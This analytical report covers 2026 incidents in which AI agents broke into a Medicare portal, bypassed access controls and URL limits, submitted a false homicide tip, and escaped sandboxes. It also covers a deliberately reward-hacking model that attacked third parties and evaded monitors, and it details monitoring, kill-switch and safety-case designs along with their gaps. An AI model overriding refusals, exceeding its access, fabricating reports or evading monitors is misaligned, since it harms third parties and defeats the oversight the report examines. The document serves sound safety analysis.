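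A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may instead behave better than usual. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malware in 60% of runs and raised this suspicion in only 2%. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, attempted it in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so AISI can't tell how much of the improvement would hold outside one. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery either, but mostly because it ran into practical obstacles, so it might well have tried if the attack had been easier.

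A high rate in simulation is therefore more informative than a low one when deciding on access. Astra's 32% is a good reason to keep it off the live internet in hacking tests, but Mythos 5.1's 0.3% is not enough to justify giving it access.

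## Ordinary web tasks that reached government and police websites

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent whose task was to research public spending on health care got into an Australian government website. It had no instructions to break into anything, unlike the agents in the hacking tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

### The Medicare portal

Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, has a website where researchers look up aggregated statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline drawn from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare site,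 found a flaw that let it give the server instructions without logging in, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or left itself a way back in. The test file did no damage, but creating it on a government server seems to go beyond research into health spending.

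Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that visits to three other Australian sites, including the Institute's, appeared "entirely normal". That description was too generous given the later timeline, which shows that the agent obtained only public information from the Institute's site but had tried to get more.

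OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. So it took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The first delay is easier to excuse because one run among billions is hard to find, whereas during the second OpenAI knew about a security flaw in a government server that anyone else might have found.

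Sam Altman said OpenAI had not worked as fast as it would like and was dealing with the most severe cases first. OpenAI has also said the industry "does not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, as CTech reported. That is true, but OpenAI could have followed the practice of security researchers, who have reported flaws to the owners of vulnerable systems for decades.

The government was also slow to respond. OpenAI's email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard of it only nine days after the email arrived. A company whose agent has broken into a government server should probably report it by phone. Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent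 hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI's agents also visited US government sites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that the information there was publicly available, and OpenAI said most of the activity it had reviewed so far involved routine research. How the agents got the information is less reassuring, since OpenAI has acknowledged that agents used log-in information they found online to reach census data.

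### What Anthropic found outside its hacking tests

On October 9, Anthropic published the first results of a search that went beyond hacking tests. Search Engine Journal reports that the company described most of what it found as persistence, in which Claude can't finish a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The cases fall into four categories.

Some cases involved exploiting software flaws. Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when it ran into an error. It found a weakness in a script on the university's server and, without permission, used it to run its own commands and complete the calculations there.

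In other cases Claude submitted forms it shouldn't have. One unreleased research model was given a practice copy of a government form, but it submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. This looks like a misunderstanding of the website, so it is a poor reason to doubt the model's alignment. But it shows that an instruction to stop before the last step works only if the model knows which step is last.

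Claude also bypassed access controls to reach public data normally available only for a fee. In one evaluation, Mythos 5 took access tokens from a file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. It did something similar with a state agency's dashboard while working for a researcher at Anthropic. These cases are the most forgivable because the sites were giving working tokens to everyone, but the agencies had still decided to charge for that kind of access.

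The last category is evading limits on Claude's own tools. Anthropic restricts the length of the web addresses that some tools will fetch, partly to block injection attacks, and several models used free online services to get around the restriction. This did not necessarily harm any website owner, but it weakened a protection against hostile pages.

Like the breaches in the hacking tests, many of these cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Anthropic also points out that the public benchmarks for comparing web search run on the live internet by default. Any laboratory that runs one with the default settings therefore sends its agents to strangers' websites, possibly thousands of times, even if nobody at the laboratory considers the test dangerous.

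### The Philadelphia tip

The case that drew the most attention involved no obstacle. An automated process at Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, on a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips, was about an unsolved homicide.

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, the model submitted a tip. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, it wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and mentioned a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect. The model also asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but left the optional name and contact fields blank.

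Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view. The tip supports that reading, since someone who wanted the police to believe it would be unlikely to cite a description that didn't exist. But the police had only the form, which appeared to come from a possible witness.

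The tip went to spam, and nobody forwarded it to the department's Real-Time Crime Center, which would have reviewed it. Officials have not explained why it went to spam, so outsiders can't tell whether another such tip would too. If it had got through, a detective might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist, or for the man the witness claimed to have seen.

Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, told the police on October 7 and met with them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Anthropic said it had shut down the automated process and added a validation step for future tests. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days, almost as long as the Australian government had waited, but Anthropic had known about the submission for only nine of those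 days.

A list of forbidden actions will always omit something. Anthropic could instead have blocked the model from submitting any form unless a task needed it, as OpenAI did with its web browsers in 2021 and 2023. Such a block matters even for a weak model, because sending a false tip takes little ability.

### Whether the impact was minimal

Anthropic said the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the break-ins it disclosed in July and September. That is probably right if impact means known damage. The Philadelphia police found no unauthorised access to their systems, and Marles made much the same judgement about Medicare.

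The affected bodies objected mainly to things other than damage to their systems. The police agreed that their safeguards had limited the impact, but said this did not make it less serious for an AI system to present "fabricated information as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". Albanese called the Medicare breach "obviously unacceptable" even though the files were not sensitive. Both also complained about how late they had learned of the incidents.

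An agency has to investigate before it can know that an incident was minor, and that work isn't counted as damage either. Services Australia's security analysts worked overnight to check OpenAI's report, and the government set up a taskforce. Some of this work was overdue anyway, since the portal was an old system with a security hole, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

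Anthropic has kept most of the organisations' names confidential, at their request, so outsiders cannot compare its judgement with theirs. Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* reports that the company said it did not want to play down the findings, because the same behaviour could do far more harm as models become more powerful. That warning is a better guide to the risk than the word "minimal", since the Philadelphia case was minor partly because of a spam filter that Anthropic neither ran nor knew about.

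Anthropic has since introduced tools that detect and block this kind of behaviour, and they blocked every reported case when it tested them. This test is a reasonable minimum, but like OpenAI's replays after the GitHub post, it covers only failures the company already knew about. For now Anthropic has also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

### An alert and a run that did not stop

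In August, OpenAI announced improvements to its sandboxes and monitoring. But on September 20, an agent in training got online through a gap in the network restrictions. It was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet, and it began sending questions to an outside chatbot. It sent at least 20, including "What is the capital of France", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. The agent is unlikely to have needed the answer to that question, so it may have been checking that the connection worked.

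Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI caught this problem much sooner than the one in July, which it took 11 days to notice. The monitor worked and a person saw the alert almost at once, but may have assumed that the software had already ended the run. A few trivial questions to a chatbot probably harmed nobody, but an agent attacking a company's servers could have done a lot of damage in the same two and a half hours.

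According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), this was the first case of unauthorised internet access that OpenAI had reported since the August changes, but there may have been others. Transluce, an independent research organisation, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn wrote.

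OpenAI paused training with tools for its most capable models and permanently abandoned this one. It later resumed training, but frontier models will have no internet access until it has stronger safeguards, according to Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Bloomberg that the question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or just "slap a Band-Aid on this".

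### How training can reward a workaround

One possible root cause is training that rewards models for getting around obstacles. Suppose a training task is to find a hospital statistic, but the page that holds it no longer loads. Over many attempts, the model usually reports that the page is down and scores nothing, but once it gets into a part of the server it isn't authorized to access, finds the number and scores full marks. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in that attempt.

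The scoring software checks only the number, so it gives the same score whether the model took a permitted route or a forbidden one. If enough tasks have this flaw, the model may learn that continuing after a refusal is generally rewarded. It could then act like the Medicare agent, which broke into a second site after the first refused it.

Developers have seen signs of this. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from training tasks that did mention one. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking a common problem in training and warns that persistence can amplify misalignment.

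Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It is also extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use, the kinds of work involved in the October cases.

### The model trained on 80 flawed environments

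In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model badly to see how far the damage could go. They trained an early version of a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's real environments. In each environment, either a model had cheated during a real training run or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. They called the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

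The researchers then put Hacker-Opus through incidents simulated by another AI model, as in AISI's replays. In one simulation, based on AISI's July test, Hacker-Opus was told in the prompt that the internet was real and that nothing outside the exercise was in scope, but it attacked a third party's systems even after describing them as real. In a version of the Hugging Face incident, it attacked the package service, stole credentials, and tried to get the answer key and take over the software that graded it.

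In a third simulation, Hacker-Opus found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the site appeared real and then attacked it. Elsewhere, it tampered with its own reward, gave advice on making bioweapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat.

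The researchers compared the model with an earlier version of it, from before the extra training in the 80 environments. The earlier version never carried out an unauthorised attack. Anthropic also ran the simulations on several of its publicly available models, and none behaved as badly. The first comparison is more useful because the two versions differ only in the extra training. It is strong evidence that this training caused the change.

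It is weaker evidence that cheating made the model more reckless. A model trained for just as long on sound versions of the same tasks would be a better comparison, since long training on hard tasks might have this effect even without cheating. The model's written reasoning does suggest that cheating was the cause, because it was strongly focused on satisfying the grader. But the model's exposure to flawed tasks was also extreme. A normal training run mixes flawed environments with many sound ones and with alignment training, which Anthropic found can substantially reduce this behaviour.

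The experiment therefore shows that heavy reward hacking can produce a model that attacks strangers, but not that reward hacking caused any particular incident. Qi and colleagues call it only a "plausible risk factor", and Anthropic says it does not believe cheating in training is the sole cause of its own incidents or other companies'. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause. The Medicare agent was OpenAI's, and an experiment on Anthropic's training environments provides little evidence about how OpenAI trained it.

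Anthropic also concluded that its work finding and fixing flawed environments is a major reason its released models behave better than Hacker-Opus. This may well be true, but those models differ from Hacker-Opus in many other ways.

The experiment's most worrying result for anyone deciding on access may be that Hacker-Opus could look normal. It appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader, or where misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. One of the researchers wrote that it was very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong. A developer relying on those tests might have given it a live browser.

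The same result makes reward hacking a better explanation for some of the web cases than for others. It fits the Medicare breach fairly well, since OpenAI was evaluating the agent and the answer probably counted towards a score. It is a poor explanation for the Philadelphia tip, because the model didn't have to bypass any restriction to use the form. When Mythos 5 queried the state agency's database without paying, it was helping a researcher with ordinary work. A habit learned in graded training might carry over to that kind of work, but Hacker-Opus behaved well without a grader, so it provides no evidence of this.

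## Who inside a laboratory can open, stop and restart access

On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff learned that agents in a hacking test were scanning the company's network, and advised that the test could continue. Ten days later the company restarted its hacking tests, although agents had just taken over one of its servers. Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic changed who makes decisions like these, how long they have to decide, and what happens when nobody does.

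### The August pauses

After OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from generating output for any run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed jobs one by one to decide which could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

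The breach was only one reason for the pause. On August 7, OpenAI had determined that its unreleased model Astra might have "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first, which makes sense because it needed that research to justify ending the pause. It restarted the largest run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*.

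Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and closed its riskier training environments for several weeks. By August 31 most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review and others needed a better classifier. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported in August that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Anthropic had probably closed some of those environments by then, so it can only have meant its overall pace.

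### From approval to shutdown at OpenAI

Research jobs at OpenAI that run model-written code now have to start inside stronger isolation. OpenAI has also tried to arrange its network so that a single break-in does not open a way to the internet, as control of one shared package service did in July.

OpenAI then has to monitor the job. Since August, it has required this for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The July hacking tests had no monitoring. For Astra, the requirement covers any use with tools. The capability threshold is reasonable for hacking, which depends heavily on ability, but it would not cover a small model doing something foolish, as when Anthropic's Haiku sent the Philadelphia police a false tip.

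OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several stages of monitoring. Activation probes, which are detectors that need little compute and read a model's internal activity, flag anything suspicious. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and if it finds cause for concern, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, which should give it some idea of how much they miss.

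Frontier training runs go directly to the reviewer without passing through the probes. The reviewer checks them only when the agent finishes a turn or condenses its memory, and an agent can take many actions in one turn. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

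This is the most important of the August changes because it changes what staff have to decide. On June 27 the responders knew that the alert was genuine but judged that the activity did not justify stopping the test. Under the new rule, that judgement would not have been enough to let the test continue, since the agents really were scanning a network they should not have been in. The rule also takes the decision away from the person waiting for the result. A month earlier, when OpenAI brought back the model that had posted to GitHub, the user could dismiss the monitor's warning and let the session continue.

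An agent could do a lot of harm even if everyone followed the rules. Up to 30 minutes could pass before the next check, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something. If staff then took another 30 minutes to decide, the response would take up to an hour and a half.

That would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face incident in July. When OpenAI replayed the incident with its new safeguards, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was a favorable test, because OpenAI had used this incident to improve the monitors. The same response time would have been too slow for the malicious package that Anthropic's Mythos 5 published,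 which ran on 15 real systems in less than an hour.

Anthropic's new classifier detects when a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly online. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. A false alarm ends one test run unnecessarily, which is a small loss compared with waiting half an hour during a real escape. Wrongly stopping a training run that has taken weeks is harder to accept, which may be why OpenAI gave people time to check.

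Penalising a model during training whenever a monitor flags it may also teach the model to avoid the flag and keep the behaviour. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid this. It also found that in some runs it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Both companies' monitors depend on reading that reasoning, so such a mistake could weaken them without triggering an alert.

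### The 20% bill

OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference (running a model to produce output) adds roughly 20% to the computing that inference needs. With a fixed supply of processors, a team can therefore run about 17% fewer monitored agents than unmonitored ones (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83). The overhead for the whole company depends on how much of its inference it monitors, and would be 10% if it monitored half. According to The Next Web, OpenAI did not state the share and says it won't pass the cost on to customers.

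An overhead of 20% for monitoring seems reasonable for the work most likely to lead to a break-in at another company. But the overhead grows with the number of agents, so research teams that want more processors will always have a reason to ask for lighter monitoring. OpenAI will need someone outside those teams to refuse these requests.

### Safety cases, and the two assumptions that failed

In September OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run begins. The people who want the run would have to explain beforehand why it is safe, instead of monitors having to find a reason to stop it. WebGPT's developers had asked for a similar burden of proof in 2021.

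The September 20 incident is a good test of what such a document would have to contain. OpenAI had said it assumed that its models had no live internet access during training, and that it would catch any successful attempt to get online. The first assumption proved false when an agent used a gap in the network restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot.

The second was half right. The monitor and the person on duty both reacted within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the run went on for about two and a half hours. If the alert was top priority, the delay was about five times what the August rule allowed. "Caught" had come to mean only that somebody would know about a problem, but the arrangement's safety depended on somebody stopping the run.

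Suppose, for illustration, that an agent escapes in one run in 100 and the monitor misses one escape in 100. A safety case that assumes every detected escape is stopped would put the chance of an uncontrolled escape at 0.01 × 0.01, or one run in 10,000. If the stop fails for one in ten detected escapes, the chance is 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about one in 900. That is about 11 times the safety case's estimate, even though the escape and miss rates it used are both correct.

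Even that calculation holds only if the failures are independent. An agent that has taken over a shared server may also be able to interfere with the monitor or the stop. In July, agents read secrets belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

By November the requirement had grown, and every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*. The rule covers evaluations as well as training, so it would have applied to the July hacking tests.

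This step could still become a formality. A researcher links each new job to a case that somebody has already approved, so one case can presumably cover many jobs. Software can confirm that the link exists, but it probably can't tell whether the case's reasoning fits the job. For example, a case written for coding tasks with no network access wouldn't cover a job that adds a package server. Researchers who start dozens of jobs a week may come to complete the step with little thought, much as Claude Code users do after many permission prompts.

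### Control Room

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that nobody can stop a strong AI system just by pulling a plug, because it runs across many computers. President Trump has said that there will always be a way to stop a dangerous AI: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." The closest thing to such a mechanism is Control Room, which OpenAI announced on November 9.

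ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how Control Room handles a job. The researcher's program registers with Control Room, identifies its approved safety case and receives an ID. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the program sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the processors. The engine checks the ID with Control Room and generates the output only if the job is allowed to continue. A person or a monitor can stop the job by having Control Room mark the ID as stopped. The engine then generates no more output for that job, even if the researcher's program keeps sending requests.

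The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the engines handle too many requests to check permission for each one. They store recent permissions and reuse them briefly, so a stopped job can continue until its stored permission expires. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

OpenAI put the control in the engines because research teams write their own programs and change them constantly. The engines have far fewer entry points, and a stop there works even if the researcher's code doesn't respond to it. This should make a failed stop like the one on September 20 less likely.

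If Control Room breaks down, the engines reject every request until it recovers. At launch this applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In July the agents' traffic knocked out the package service. If agents did the same to Control Room, they would shut themselves down. But an ordinary fault in Control Room can also halt the company's research, and after a few disruptive outages people may press for exceptions.

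Control Room cannot prevent the first harmful act. The 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitor has noticed a problem and decided to intervene, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The false tip in Philadelphia took one submission, and OpenAI could not take back the post to GitHub once other people had read it. Only blocking the action or the connection would help against harms like these.

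Refusing a model's output also does not end what the model has already started. A script launched by an agent may keep running after the agent stops responding, unless someone also shuts down the sandbox. Control Room might still have disrupted the July breach, because the agents had to keep reasoning for days to get from one server to the next.

CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room and no figures for how often the system has stopped a job or responded to a false alarm. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI says its released products run on more centralised systems, which it can already take down by other means.

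### Closing the connection

Both companies eventually took the simpler step of removing live internet access. Anthropic ended it for all its internal evaluations on October 9. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with its frontier models cut off from the live internet, and announced the restriction on October 23. The restriction was still in place on November 18, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*.

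Each company withdrew access for the kind of work in which its own agents had most recently got out. Anthropic's withdrawal applies to evaluations, where most of the cases in its October report arose, and OpenAI's applies to frontier training, where the September agent got out.

OpenAI has made restoring access conditional on stronger safeguards, and Anthropic has also treated its cut-off as temporary. "Stronger" is too vague to settle an argument between a safety team and a research team that wants its access back. Anthropic's August rules for outside testers contain a better condition, that someone can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. OpenAI would not have met that condition on September 20, because it detected the run but did not halt it for hours.

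Cutting off internet access makes research harder. A laboratory that runs the public web-search benchmarks on stored pages can't easily compare its scores with those of a competitor that runs them on the live web. Training also becomes less effective, since a model learns to handle broken forms and slow sites by practising on them.

Offline tests are also less realistic, because a model that recognises a simulation, as Astra usually did, may behave differently in it. If a developer keeps a model offline throughout training and testing, the model first uses the real web after release, when customers are already using it.

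Released products still have web access, so a customer can ask Claude to search the live internet while Anthropic's own evaluators cannot. This looks backwards but is partly defensible, because a released model comes with safeguards that many internal tests lack, though customers run far more sessions than evaluators do. The companies have withdrawn access only where no paying customer would lose it, as one would expect if products built on web access have made it hard to take away.

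On balance, the withdrawals look right for now. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was researching public spending on health care, and a stored copy of the published statistics would have been enough for much of that work. A developer could check what stored pages can't show by running a small live test shortly before release, with the release safeguards on, a person watching, and websites whose owners have agreed to take part. This would lose far less realism than a permanent ban and put far fewer strangers at risk than thousands of unattended runs.

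### Who has the last word

OpenAI's rules give safety staff more power during an emergency than before or after one. When an alert arrives, the three teams must establish that it is false. The natural reading is that a safety engineer who remains unconvinced can force a pause even if the researchers disagree. But OpenAI has not said what happens when the teams disagree, and the phrase "expected to pause" is weaker than "must".

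The company's leaders make the larger decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Safety staff can advise against a release or a safeguard they consider too weak, but they cannot overrule the executives. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August because its models are reaching thresholds mostly set in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

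In 2025 OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that decisions about safety and security would come before financial considerations (Fortune, 2025). That promise gives Zico Kolter, who leads the board's safety committee, a firmer basis for objecting than a blog post does. But the committee can use it only if it hears about a problem in time, and in May and June 2026 the warnings did not even reach the leaders responsible for handling the July incident.

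Anthropic offers a clearer example of safety work taking priority over research. In April 2026 its security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which displaced other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training for a time, and most new product features stopped. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work. The security team evidently had the authority to interrupt the company's work, but Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially third-party ones, where the break-ins happened.

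Anthropic had agreed to pause development of a model if it found certain capabilities, but softened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a pause by one laboratory may hand the lead to a less careful one, but it also makes Anthropic's decision to pause depend partly on its rivals' progress.

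Other developers have mostly published rules for these larger decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that such policies commonly include some internal and external oversight and a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. That commitment would not have helped much on June 27, when people had to decide whether one test should continue and needed to know who could end it and on what evidence. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers part of this, and the other laboratories could adopt it without agreeing about superintelligence.

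Restarting gets less attention than stopping. OpenAI promised in August to clarify who can approve a restart, but did not name the person or team at the time. The choice will matter more as stopping becomes automatic. OpenAI has told two members of Congress that it is working towards fully autonomous shutdown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Software would then end a dangerous run without human approval, and the researchers whose run was stopped would want to restart it.

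Whoever decides whether to restart access should face the same burden of proof as the staff answering an alert, and should not work for the team whose run has stopped. Proof that the known fault has been fixed is not enough. OpenAI's responders had that proof on July 6, and agents found another way out within two days. Before restarting, OpenAI could have let a model attack the rebuilt package service under supervision, as Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do with their sandboxes. This would have kept hacking tests paused for a few more days.

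## What governments, courts and outside evaluators can decide

No law required OpenAI to get outside permission before it restarted its hacking tests on July 7, 2026, or required Anthropic and Irregular to show an inspector that their test machines were offline. Current laws on such work mostly require companies to plan for risks and report accidents. Judges can order a company to stop, but nobody took these cases to court until agents had broken into something.

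### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But Article 55 does not require anyone to approve a test or a training run in advance.

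The Act is much weaker inside a laboratory. It applies to models that a developer has placed on the market and exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also suggests that the Act doesn't cover a model used only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply to them.

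The Commission could argue that the Act applies because Article 55 mentions risks that stem from a model's development, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a small share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. But the Act's definition of real-world testing describes a planned trial, which fits escaped agents poorly. The Act probably covers a released model that misbehaves in a test, but probably not a model kept inside the laboratory, where safeguards are often weakest.

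The duty to report applies to serious incidents, defined as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The posts on the German wiki probably don't meet that definition. Claude Opus 4.7's entry into a company's live database might, if it exposed Europeans' personal data. According to TNW, the enforcement unit has roughly 36 people, and as of August 25 no European authority had said publicly that a company had notified it of any of the summer's breaches. A company may still have reported one privately.

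### State laws in California, Illinois and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from this internal use, normally every three months. The law gives the office no power to halt the work, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

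SB 53's reporting rule is narrower than its planning rule. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their own records, so California could argue that OpenAI had to report the breach. OpenAI could answer that the risk of a catastrophe had not grown. The Medicare breach almost certainly falls outside the rule.

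New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both took much longer than that to report the Medicare breach and the false homicide tip after finding them. The new deadline would be a clear improvement, but only for incidents serious enough that the law requires a report. Both states require companies to report to state officials, so the owner of the affected website may still hear nothing.

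Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. An auditor could ask why warnings from May never reached the OpenAI leaders who handled the July incident, which might lead the company to fix the problem. But audits mostly cover work already done, so they would rarely stop a test in progress.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The incidents weren't necessarily successful attacks, and some may have been as harmless as asking a chatbot for the capital of France. But OpenAI had announced in September that it would lean towards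 disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, so the gap of more than 50 needs explaining.

Bonta accuses OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law of misleading the public about the safety of its testing and of letting agents into other people's systems without authorisation. His second claim is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports his argument that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

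The claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove than the nuisance claim, to which OpenAI can reply that nobody can learn how dangerous a model is without testing it. Bonta's office says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI has since admitted that it did not run its monitors on the July hacking tests. If California can show that the assurances covered those tests, OpenAI will struggle to defend them.

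The state wants an injunction, repayment of anything OpenAI gained through the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The sum could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The injunction would matter more because Bonta wants it to make OpenAI test and develop its models safely, and a judge could end up setting conditions for future tests.

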